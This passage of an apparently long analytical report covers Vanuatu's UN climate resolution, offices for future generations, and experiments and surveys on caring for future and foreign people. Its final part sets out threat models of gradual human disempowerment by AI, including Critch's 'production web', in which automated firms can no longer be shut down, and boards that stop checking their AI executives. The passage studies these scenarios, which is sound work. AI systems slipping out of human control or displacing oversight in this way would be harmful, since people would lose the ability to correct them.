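Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly instead. In February 2026 it circulated a draft resolution demanding full compensation for climate damage, according to PINA's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). After negotiations and several proposed amendments, the Assembly adopted a resolution on the ICJ's climate opinion on 20 May by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the US and Yemen voted against.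 The requests listed in allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026) are mostly general, asking states to take all possible steps to avoid significant damage to the climate, carry out their Paris pledges and cooperate in good faith.

The vote is a rare case where the consensus rule did not block the islands, and it shows how few governments will openly oppose them. But the Assembly, like the climate conference, can't collect money. The resolution may matter more in court, since the International Bar Association's *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action* suggests that future climate lawsuits will refer to it.

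PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026) reported that Vanuatu called in November for the opinion to guide the conference in Antalya. But the conference's guidance to the Loss and Damage Fund did not mention adequate resources. Seventeen months after the opinion, states have mainly used it in speeches and resolutions. Seventeen months is not very long in international law, and the threat of a lawsuit could still give the islands some of the leverage they have always lacked. How much leverage depends on whether a court ever orders a large emitter to pay, and whether the emitter then pays.

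### Offices for future generations

An office can act before the harm happens and look at decisions that nobody would take to court. Three governments have tried giving one person this job:

| Office | Main powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations (2001) | Could demand information from government bodies and give an opinion on bills before parliament voted | Parliament left the post empty after 2006 and later abolished it |
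| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations (2008) | Could investigate complaints, obtain documents, go to court and try to halt harmful projects | Became a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012 |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2016) | Can review public bodies and make recommendations, which they have to answer publicly | Still exists |

Israel's only commissioner was a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He had no veto, but parliament had to give him time to prepare his opinions, so he could delay a bill. This was a useful threat when a government was in a hurry to pass its budget. When his five-year term ended, members of parliament complained about the cost of the office and how much it could interfere in their work, and they did not replace him.

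Hungary's commissioner, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, had stronger powers. His office took complaints from the public and could intervene in court cases about the environment. A new government won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, which made the job a deputy post under a single ombudsman for all basic rights. The deputy for future generations can still investigate and give opinions, but has fewer staff and can usually take formal action only through the ombudsman.

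The Welsh commissioner works under the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The act requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do, and to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. The public bodies themselves judge whether their reason is good, and the commissioner can't fine them or stop a project. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, publicly opposed a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government dropped the plan in 2019, citing its cost and environmental impact. Howe's opposition may have helped, but the cost alone was a good reason for a small government to drop the plan.

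The two offices that could slow a government down lost their powers within about five years, and the one that can only advise has survived. Three cases can't prove much, and there are other explanations. Hungary's reform also demoted the ombudsman for minorities, so the government was not singling out future generations. Labour created the Welsh office and governed Wales for its first ten years, so the office had not yet faced a hostile government. But one would expect this pattern if such offices have no supporters who can punish politicians for closing them.

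Governments also resist courts, as the Swiss parliament and the Montana legislature did, but neither abolished the courts. Banks, employers and homeowners need judges to enforce contracts and protect property, and would object if a government closed the courts. Future people benefit a little from sharing the courts with people who have leverage, a protection that an office serving only the unborn lacks.

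The newest commitments are weak in the same way as the Welsh office, or weaker. In September 2024 the UN's members adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, which defines future generations as those that do not yet exist and promises to take their interests into account. It notes a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations but does not create the post. The European Union has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, since December 2024, but he is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. Like other commissioners, he can propose policies but cannot veto those of his colleagues.

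### Who chose the people who speak for the unborn?

Unlike voters, unborn people cannot choose a representative or remove one who serves them badly. Anyone who claims to speak for them is in effect self-appointed, or was chosen by people alive now, and may be presenting their own opinions as those of future generations.

Leonen (2015), a judge on the Philippine Supreme Court, argued against the *Minors Oposa* ruling in his opinion on *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait v. Angelo Reyes*, a suit that lawyers had brought in the name of whales and dolphins to stop oil exploration. He agreed with the result but called suing on the animals' behalf "feigned representation", and he had the same objection to suing for the unborn. He argued that people who live later will face different circumstances, and that a judgment won in their name today could prevent them from making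 their own choices. He would prefer to abandon the precedent. Otherwise, he would allow such suits only if there is a clear legal basis, an existing right, an imminent catastrophe and no possible conflict of interest among the people represented, including those not yet born. The last condition would rule out nearly every case, because people born in 2150 will disagree with each other about most things.

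Future people will almost certainly want drinkable water and land above sea level, and most climate cases don't depend on knowing much more than that, though Leonen is right that nobody knows what they will want in detail. Refusing to let anyone speak for them also limits their choices. People in 2100 can still cut down a forest that a court saved by mistake, but they can't get back an ancient forest that loggers mistakenly cleared. This argument is weaker when protection costs a lot of money, since a country that gives up economic growth to cut emissions will leave its descendants poorer in other ways.

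Courts appoint guardians for small children, who do not choose them. A judge can remove a bad guardian, and a parliament could likewise remove a bad commissioner for future generations. The commissioner would then be accountable only to people alive now, whose interests may conflict with those of the unborn. Israel's parliament had that kind of control over its commissioner and used it to end the office.

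Where the constitution itself mentions future generations, judges can also point out that they are enforcing a decision living people made democratically. Elected politicians added the German clause in 1994, and Montana's voters approved theirs in 1972. The European Court of Human Rights is in a weaker position, because its convention dates from 1950 and does not mention the climate. Swiss voters had rejected a stricter CO2 law in 2021, which made it easy for politicians to say that foreign judges were overruling the people. But in 2023 voters approved a target of net zero emissions by 2050, so the court was partly asking Switzerland to plan properly for something it had already chosen.

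The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli has proposed that if at least a third of a parliament's members think a bill would seriously harm future people, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum. No one would be appointed to speak for the unborn, and everyone with power under the scheme would answer to living voters, which meets most of the democratic objection. But the scheme could only block new laws, not force a government to cut emissions, and it would protect future people only as far as living voters and their representatives cared about them.

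## Experiments and surveys on caring for people who cannot pay back

Poor countries without strong allies, like future people under Ekeli's scheme, depend on the goodwill of voters who owe them nothing. Researchers have measured this goodwill with surveys that ask people what they would give, and with games in which players share real money with strangers who can't return the favour. Most people seem to care, but they rarely rank these payments among their top priorities, and in the games goodwill often fails unless a rule binds everyone.

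### A pool that refills only if people hold back

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, designed what they call the Intergenerational Goods Game:

1. Five players, who make up one generation, share a pool of 100 units. Each can take up to 20.
2. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for five new players.
3. If they take more than 50, the pool stays empty and all later generations get nothing.
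4. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another one follows.

A player always earns the most by taking 20 units, because their pay doesn't depend on what happens to the pool afterwards. The players were Americans recruited online. They could earn a bonus of up to $1, so taking a fair share of 10 units cost them about 50 cents.

When players decided individually, 68% took 10 units or fewer, but only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation were full when it arrived, and no pool was still full at the fourth. If four players in a group of five each take exactly 10 units, the group's total will exceed 50 if the fifth takes more than 10. With 68% of players taking 10 or fewer, the chance that all five in a group do so is 0.68⁵, or about 15%.

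Hauser and colleagues then ran 20 games with a vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and all of them had to take the median (middle) amount. Every pool survived to the end of its game. A group now needed only three moderate players, which would happen about 81% of the time if 68% of players were moderate. But the share of moderate players also rose, to 88%, which raises the chance to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues think the share rose because some people will hold back only if they know that others can't take advantage of them.

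The vote saved the pool because most players cared a little about later players, and it stopped a greedy minority from overruling them. Selfish voters would not have saved it, because the whole benefit went to later players. In an ordinary shared fishery, a selfish person can vote for a limit because they will catch more fish next year. If most players had been greedy, the same rule would have forced the others to empty the pool too.

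The vote also had to bind everyone. In another version, three players were bound by a vote among themselves and the other two could take what they liked. Simulations based on the players' decisions suggest only 1.5% of pools would survive 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84% under the full vote. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, which had little power over countries that stayed out.

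They also report that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones have more sustainable energy policies. This is weaker evidence than the game, because democracies differ from dictatorships in many ways and a country's score on the energy index also depends on how secure and affordable its supply is.

### When someone else gets the reward

Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, used larger sums. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. Over ten rounds they could pay into a common account, anonymously, and if the group reached €120 it earned a bonus of €45 per player. A group that fell short had a 90% chance of losing the bonus. What varied was when the bonus came and who benefited:

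| What happened to the €45 bonus | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|
| Players got it the next day | 7 of 10 |
| Players got it seven weeks later | 4 of 11 |
| It paid for planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit future generations | 0 of 11 |

In the first two versions, players earn more by cooperating. Each ends up with €65 if everyone contributes €20, but can expect only about €44.50 if nobody contributes. In the oak tree version, a player who contributes €20 goes home with €20 instead of €40. This version therefore changes both who benefits and how long they wait, and who benefits probably matters more. With so few groups, the difference between one day and seven weeks could easily be due to chance, but the difference between seven successes in ten and none in eleven is unlikely to be.

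Some of the students may not have cared much about oak trees. Jacquet also notes in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* that groups would probably have cooperated more if players could have punished each other or earned a reputation. Jochem Marotzke, a co-author, concluded in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that climate protection will work only if those making the effort also gain something soon, for example by exporting clean technology. That conclusion goes further than the results, since Hauser's voters saved the pool without gaining anything themselves. But Jacquet's students had no way to bind each other, and in both studies groups without a binding rule usually failed to protect the people who came later.

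*Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) found that players left more in the pool when they had a 50% chance of inheriting it themselves. The effect disappeared when the researchers played a recording of people chatting, perhaps because it made players feel part of a larger crowd. The effect may not be very reliable outside the laboratory if background noise can cancel it.

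*Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two experiments in which people chose more selfishly if the later players belonged to another group. The first had 1,393 participants, in arbitrary groups created by the experimenters, and the second had 1,781, who were Japanese or Chinese. This is a bad sign for people in hot, poor countries in 2100, most of whom are not yet born and will be foreign to most of the voters whose governments could help them.

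### Giving the unborn a spokesperson

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo thinks that people can take pleasure in doing something for later generations, but that markets and elections discourage it. He and his colleagues developed exercises called future design, in which some participants speak as if they belonged to a future generation.

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment. Groups of three people had ten minutes to choose between an option that paid them more but left less for later groups and a sustainable option that left later groups as well off as they were. In some groups, one member was assigned to represent future generations. According to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, 60% of groups with a representative chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of groups without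 one.

The representative, much like the Welsh commissioner, could speak but not veto the group's choice, and still persuaded many groups. But 40% of the groups with a representative took the selfish option, compared with 72% of the others. If each selfish choice does the same damage, a representative cuts the damage by a bit less than half. The instructions may also have influenced the result, because a student asked to speak for the future can guess what the experimenter hopes to see. A cabinet minister facing an election might be harder to persuade.

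In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had each participant choose alone, without a representative for future generations, in 36 situations with different payoffs. The unsustainable option paid the participant X and cost later generations D, while the sustainable option paid X − D and cost them nothing. If X is $12 and D is $3, a participant gets an extra $3 by making later generations $3 worse off. Some participants first imagined themselves in the next generation and said what they would want the present one to do. These participants chose the sustainable option more often.

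This is useful evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one persuasive person in the room, though Saijo is an author of both studies. Future design is also used outside the laboratory. SOIF's *The promise of future design* describes it as a growing field of practice and research, and the Japanese town of Yahaba has asked residents to imagine living in 2060 while they help plan local services. However, those residents were planning for their own town, which is easier than paying for a sea wall in another country, such as Bangladesh.

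### What students and small stakes can show

These experiments test rules well. Hauser and colleagues randomly assigned people to play with or without a vote, so the vote must have caused the difference between the groups. The experiments are much worse at measuring how much people would sacrifice for the future in real life, where the cost is far more than 50 cents.

Hauser and colleagues answer that in other games about sharing and trust, Americans recruited online have behaved much like laboratory players with ten times as much at stake. This is reassuring about stakes of $5, but not about costs as large as a heating bill. In their own game, people were less generous when they had to give up more. Each time the researchers lowered the limit on what a group could take by ten units, the chance of saving the pool fell by about 15 percentage points, even with a vote. At a limit of 30, a fair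 share meant giving up 70% of the possible bonus instead of half.

The players also differed from the public. Hauser and colleagues excluded roughly half of their recruits for failing a quiz on the rules, and students are younger and better educated than most voters. When Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo ran a similar game in Bangladesh, far more rural groups than urban ones chose the sustainable option, so results from one university town may not hold elsewhere. Real generations are related to each other, unlike those in the game. Hauser and colleagues expect family ties to make people more generous, and inequality and uncertainty to make them less so.

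### What people say they would pay

Surveys reach a much wider range of people, but respondents usually don't have to give any money. The largest, reported in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre and colleagues, 2024), was based on interviews with 129,902 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and another 6% said they would give less. The share willing to give 1% was lower in the richest fifth of countries (62%) than in the poorest fifth (78%).

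The answers are somewhat related to behaviour. In a separate sample of about 2,000 Americans, those who said yes gave 43% more real money to a climate charity than those who said no. But those who said no still gave a fair amount, so the survey question doesn't separate the generous from the selfish very well. The question also doesn't mention foreigners, so someone who agrees to "fight global warming" may be thinking of solar panels on the local school.

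Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, asked 8,000 people in the US, France, Germany, Spain and the UK directly about sending money abroad. Their "Global Climate Scheme" would limit the world's emissions, sell permits to companies and divide the revenue equally among all adults. Although respondents learned that the typical person in their country would lose money, 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported the scheme.

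Support for ordinary aid was more conditional. About 62% wanted their country to give more, but only 17% wanted this unconditionally. The others most often wanted to be sure that the money would reach people in need.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports similar support in a survey from January and February 2026, in which 73.5% of respondents in nine OECD countries backed rich countries giving 0.5% of GDP as aid to governments of poor ones. The main donor countries gave about 0.33% of national income in aid in 2024, and several have since made large cuts.

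### Who should pay for loss and damage?

When Fabre and colleagues asked about payments to compensate poor countries for climate damage, support ranged from 55% in the US to 81% in Spain. These figures exclude people who said they were indifferent, so support among all respondents was lower. In a European Investment Bank survey that Rappler reported in 2023, more than 60% of people in the EU and the US agreed that their country should provide funds for adaptation and for loss and damage.

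Support for compensating climate damage is strongest when someone else pays. Oxfam America's *Global survey finds 8 out of 10 people support taxing oil* reports that about eight in ten people in a 2025 poll of 13 countries favoured taxing oil and gas companies for climate damage. The poll was for Greenpeace and Oxfam, which both campaign for such a tax. A 2026 survey by the Australia Institute, a think tank that also campaigns on the issue, had similar results. George (2026), in *Make polluters pay*, reports that 54% of Australians wanted fossil fuel companies to bear the costs of climate damage, up from 37% in 2024, and that only 4% thought taxpayers should bear most of them. The Loss and Damage Fund, however, gets its money mainly from taxpayers.

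The studies in *Capacity versus responsibility* consistently found more support for climate aid to fellow citizens than to people abroad. *Perceptions and underpinnings of climate justice demands* found wide support for helping the most vulnerable countries but less for accepting climate refugees. Older respondents were more supportive than younger ones, which the researchers had not expected.

*Who Should Pay for Climate Change?* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Davide Pace and Johanna Kober tested whether voters would change their minds if they knew the facts. Over 80% of the 1,126 UK participants underestimated Britain's share of historical emissions. Pace and Kober told some of them the correct figures, and they accepted these but did not change their views on policy. Most participants had weighed several principles, such as who polluted and who can afford to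 pay, so correcting one figure may not have mattered much to them.

### Why so little gets paid

By May 2026, donors had paid $456 million into the Loss and Damage Fund, or about 32 cents for each person in the world's high-income countries. By contrast, 1% of a $50,000 income is $500 a year. The comparison is a little unfair because the 1% would cover all kinds of climate action, many of which governments already fund, but the gap is too large for this to explain much of it.

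Fabre and colleagues used a list experiment to test whether people meant it when they said they supported the Global Climate Scheme. Some respondents saw a list of policies and others saw the same list with the scheme added. Each person was asked only how many of the policies they supported, so nobody had to reveal a view on the scheme itself. The average count was 0.62 higher with the scheme on the list, which implies that about 62% supported it, compared with 65% who said so openly. That difference is small enough to be chance. Support among Europeans fell from 76% to 69% when the researchers offered them a petition and promised to send the result to the office of their head of state or government.

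Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, tested whether people support international redistribution only because they expect it not to happen. He surveyed 12,001 people in 11 countries and told half of them about recent steps towards international transfers. This made them seven points more likely to expect large transfers. If their support were insincere, it should have fallen, but it rose by one percentage point. Because expectations changed so little, this is only weak evidence that the support is not purely insincere.

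Even sincere support may not last through a political fight. Americans' support for the climate scheme was 11 points lower after they read six arguments against it and three in favour. In a YouGov poll of six European countries published just before COP31, people liked tree planting and taxes on big emitters but opposed higher fuel duty and limits on meat, according to Federalna's *Istraživanje otkrilo paradoks* (2026). In Fabre's survey, by contrast, majorities preferred globally coordinated climate policies to the status quo even if the policies doubled the price of heating fuel and red meat. People may accept a sacrifice more readily if everyone makes it, or if no government has proposed it.

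Misjudging others' willingness to give also plays a part. Respondents in Andre and colleagues' survey guessed that 43% of their compatriots would give 1% of their income, but the true figure was 69%, and people underestimated it in all 125 countries. Those who expected more of others were also more willing to give. If that link were causal, correcting the error could raise willingness by about 12 percentage points, but people may just assume that others think as they do. Fabre adds that voters also underestimate support for national climate policies, but that this has not kept those policies out of politics.

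Low priority fits the evidence better. When Fabre asked people at the start of the survey what concerned them, they wrote about the cost of living and hardly ever about global inequality. When they divided the revenue from a wealth tax among five uses, they gave an average of 17.5% to public services in poor countries, slightly less than the 20% of an equal split. A political programme gained about four points if it included a global tax on millionaires that sent 30% of the revenue to poor countries. That could matter in a close election, but most voters would choose a party for other reasons.

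*How Much do People Care about Climate Natural Disasters?* (2026) estimates that doubling the number of disasters in a region would lower average life satisfaction there by less than one percentage point, because most people escape direct harm. The paper concludes that most voters may give little support to expensive climate policies until disasters are far more common.

Political institutions let governments pay little for causes that voters rank low. A voter in Germany or Canada chooses a party for its position on dozens of issues and never votes on the Loss and Damage Fund alone, so a minister can cut the contribution without much risk. The people who would put the Fund first live in other countries or are not yet born. Governments are also free to decide how much they give, like the two unbound players in Hauser's game. Many voters want proof that aid reaches people in need, but the Fund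 had none to offer by late October 2026 because it had not yet paid anyone.

Most voters would accept a climate scheme without worldwide participation, though. In Fabre's survey, acceptance fell only from 68% to 65% when the participating countries covered a third of world emissions instead of nearly three quarters. Governments that wanted to pay more could therefore probably do so without waiting for the US or China. Voters may also be giving climate higher priority. Learmonth (2026) reports in *European attitudes to climate change, net zero and renewable energy* that in nine of the ten countries polled in August, more people than a year earlier put climate among their top three issues. If low priority is the main obstacle, and if this concern lasts and extends to people abroad, contributions should rise in the Fund's first fundraising round in 2027.

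## The argument that humans could lose their leverage to AI

Voters in rich countries accept that their governments give very little to flood victims in Nepal, but they would not accept the closure of their local schools. Governments look after their own citizens partly because citizens can vote them out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) stresses that governments also depend on their citizens for labour, tax revenue and military service. If AI supplied these instead, most people could lose their leverage even if nobody set out to take it from them.

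### How institutions could stop needing people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
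4. Some systems already reward things that harm people, such as addictive products, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system leads to losses in the others.
6. In the end people can't command resources or affect decisions, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

None of this requires an AI system that wants power. A company that keeps human managers may simply lose business to one that doesn't.

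Farmers, sailors and baristas provide a cup of coffee because they are paid, and the customer can buy it because an employer needs the customer's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so businesses have good reason to make what people want. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, that reason would weaken. Companies would have plenty of reasons to switch from workers to AI, since they can copy it cheaply, run it all night and pay it no minimum wage. The switch could also reinforce itself, because fewer students will train for a job they expect AI to take.

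Culture has a looser safeguard, since a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to die out too. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the fairly harmless early example of Sydney, an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

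States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families takes a risk. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove much of that risk. The paper cites rentier states as an example of governments that depend less on their people, though some of those states treat their citizens well.

The fifth step is the hardest to judge. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy coffee again, but they now depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. AI companies can also use some of their profits to lobby against the tax. But good conditions can reinforce each other too. A critic asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't help keep one another that way. Voters could use the state to protect their incomes, then use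 those incomes to defend their rights. Which of these happens probably depends on how much influence people have left when they start to resist.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume that AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption seems reasonable to explore given recent progress, but we can't infer from it how institutions will respond.

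### Staying rich while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on investments or state payments, while AI systems make most economic decisions | AI firms outbid people for land, energy and materials |
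| Culture | People enjoy plenty of art and entertainment but have little say in how culture develops | AI systems manipulate people, or produce a culture they can't follow |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems write and carry out most policy | The state treats people as a nuisance, and they can't understand or resist its rules |

They compare the relative version to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these communities have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, but the communities have little power within the countries around them.

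People can delegate decisions without losing power, as they often do with doctors and pension managers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic way to restore it. Shareholders who never attend a meeting still have power if they can sack the board. But that right may give them very little power if only the company's AI understands the business and can run it.

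People could also lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the most successful teams are those whose human members approve whatever the AI proposes, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people value, even while employment figures look healthy.

### The production web

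In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a physical version of this danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, companies buy software that helps managers and soon replaces them, and companies that refuse it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and power supply begin to trade with each other and with factories run by robots, until this "production web" needs nothing from outside and the last human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

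At first almost everyone is better off. Goods are so cheap that regulators can't show harm to consumers, the main test in American competition law. Eventually people realise that the firms are pursuing production for its own sake, but by then they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended factories. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until people can no longer survive.

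This is an externality on the largest scale. No firm has to want anyone dead, and each can leave the air for others to protect. Critch tells three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All three end the same way because competition drives them. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there whoever is in front and even if one person wanders off. Fixing or shutting down one AI system might not be enough to prevent it.

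### Why would firms let their owners starve?

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems do what the people they work for want), thought the story left out a crucial step. Shareholders want to eat and breathe, so why would an AI chief executive aligned with them use the company's wealth in a way that kills them? Competition explains why firms produce and invest a great deal, but not why nobody spends any of the proceeds on people.

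Christiano also argued that supporting people costs too little to ruin a company. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, and one owner reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on living well. By Christiano's estimate, that owner's share of world wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, leaving the owner thousands of times richer. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share would fall by only about a third.

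Critch answered that the owners would fail to reach a bargain with each other. At first, a board meets its AI chief executive regularly to check that it still understands what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so when rivals drop theirs, the board tells the AI to act without asking. The AI may even warn the board that it will serve them less well. Every board wishes all the others would slow down, but they can't agree to do so, and antitrust law may stop them from trying. Countries in the climate talks face a similar problem. Critch accepted that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but thought ignoring human values could still give firms an advantage early on.

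Christiano considers an AI system misaligned if it drifts away from its owners' wishes unless they keep checking it, and he thinks alignment research should fix this. So the disagreement is partly about what to call the problem. The two sides also disagreed about how much firms gain by cutting people out, and neither had evidence that could settle the question.

Another participant, Carl Shulman, doubted that governments would stand by. A few of them control a large part of the world's economy, and they regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else. He expected leaders to act more as they have on nuclear war than on climate change. Critch still saw a 10% or greater chance this century that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity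 died out.

Christiano's objection seems strong for owners. A firm that obeys its shareholders has little reason to let them starve when feeding them is cheap. But it has no duty to obey people who own no shares, so they would depend on the goodwill of owners or the state.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, worry more about how powerful people would behave. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies have offered free meals and laundry because their staff could leave for a competitor.

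Drago and Laine expect office jobs to disappear from the bottom up. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work better than a person for $10,000 a year. The firm stops hiring graduates, then dismisses its junior staff and later their managers. Competitors that hesitate lose money. In time, states collect most of their revenue from AI and gain much less from educating people. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of countries that live off oil or minerals.

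According to this argument, losing human leverage to AI would probably be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run them. It could also freeze the social order, because people born poor could no longer get rich through talent, while those who already owned capital could buy as much AI labour as they liked. In the best case, the world would resemble a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but few people can change anything.

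Even a government that got all its revenue from data centres would still have to win elections. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. It also notes that the gains from automation must go somewhere, although economists can't yet say where.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is less confident that votes will be enough. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that voters may elect politicians who promise to protect human jobs, but that competition with other countries will stop them from keeping that promise. He also expects trouble if 30–40% of people have no job and plenty of time to protest. A government might restrict their freedoms to keep the state from collapsing. When Wiblin pointed out that people with more time and AI help would be more powerful activists, Duvenaud agreed and said this was why governments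 would crack down. They might also pay people to stay calm, as Saudi Arabia did in 2011, but a government with reliable robot police would have less reason to.

### Elites who no longer need workers

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho develops a similar idea further. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, starts from the theory that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent strikes and riots. His worst case depends on four main assumptions:

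- AI and robots can do nearly all the work that elites need.
- Displaced workers can't move into new jobs that AI does worse.
- Elites support democracy and public services mainly because they need workers or fear unrest.
- Surveillance and absorbing virtual worlds make unrest less likely.

If all four hold, elites lose their material reasons to pay for schools, health care or a universal basic income, and may dismantle what already exists. This could happen even if AI were cheap and available to everyone rather than controlled by a few companies. Economic power would be spread more widely, but employers could still do without workers.

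Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, hires cooks and gardeners, and pays tax at several points. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make robots that cook, build and farm for the household. The family would then buy and sell very little, so there would be few transactions to tax, and measured GDP could fall even as the family lived in luxury. The family would also depend less on other people than a feudal lord did, since a lord needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith, and had to live among them.

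The example probably exaggerates how easily the rich could escape tax, because a government could still tax the family's land and factory. The assumption about motives also describes many people too bleakly, since surveys and experiments find real concern for others. But people may care less about those they never meet, and Carvalho expects elites to withdraw from the rest of society. Some evidence supports the assumption about unrest. Carvalho cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after protests and that the purchases helped quell unrest.

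Carvalho also argues that people who expect AI to outperform them may study less, which would let AI overtake them sooner. He calls the whole scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also bring great wealth and freedom.

### Countries with little to sell but labour

An American who loses a job to AI can vote for a government that taxes American AI companies, but a garment worker in Bangladesh can't. *We may miss the sweatshops*, a 2026 essay in The Argument, explains why automation could hit poor countries especially hard. Almost every country that has become rich since Britain's industrial revolution started with textiles, which take many workers and fairly simple machines to make. Some people may always prefer a human yoga teacher, but customers in rich countries buy clothes from poor countries because they are cheap, and hardly any will pay extra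 for socks made by a person.

Poor people could also find it harder to move abroad. The best economic argument for immigration is that migrants do useful work. If robots did that work, voters might see new arrivals mainly as people who need benefits. Poor countries would still have minerals to sell, but a mining company with robots would need only the government's permission, not local workers. Whoever controlled the government would collect the money, which would make a coup very tempting.

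The essay also gives some reasons for hope. Cheap AI could provide teaching, medical advice and engineering help, and countries could produce more for their own people. Robots would have to become very cheap to undercut someone who sews for a few dollars a day, so factory workers in poor countries might keep their jobs longer than office workers in rich ones. But if they do lose those jobs, there is little precedent for rich countries paying enough to compensate them, and the Loss and Damage Fund is not encouraging.

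In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), Leicht worries about the 193 countries that have no leading AI developer to tax or regulate. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the initial list included no firms or governments outside the United States. Leicht expects the relative disempowerment of whole countries, with those on the "periphery" continuing to get richer while their share of the world economy shrinks and they have less and less to offer the countries that lead in AI.

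Leicht mainly has in mind places such as Japan and Europe, which have advanced industries to bargain with. Poorer countries have fewer such assets, and Carvalho expects them to have very little bargaining power unless they control something scarce, such as rare minerals. They may also struggle to tax foreign AI companies, which can shift profits to tax havens. Small island states are already in much the same position in the climate talks, where they have little that other countries need.

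### What the labour share shows

The labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working, is a rough measure of how much an economy still depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60% in the United States for more than a century. Employees' pay and benefits alone come to roughly half of gross domestic income.

The 60% figure includes an estimate for the work of self-employed people, while the lower one covers only employees, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the share has dropped by ten points.

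We would expect workers' share of national income to fall if AI were starting to replace them, but a fall could have other causes. Carvalho blames an earlier fall on companies moving production to China and on weaker unions. Pay can also rise while the share falls. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 and total pay rises from 50 to 80, workers are much better off, but their share has fallen from 50% to 40%.

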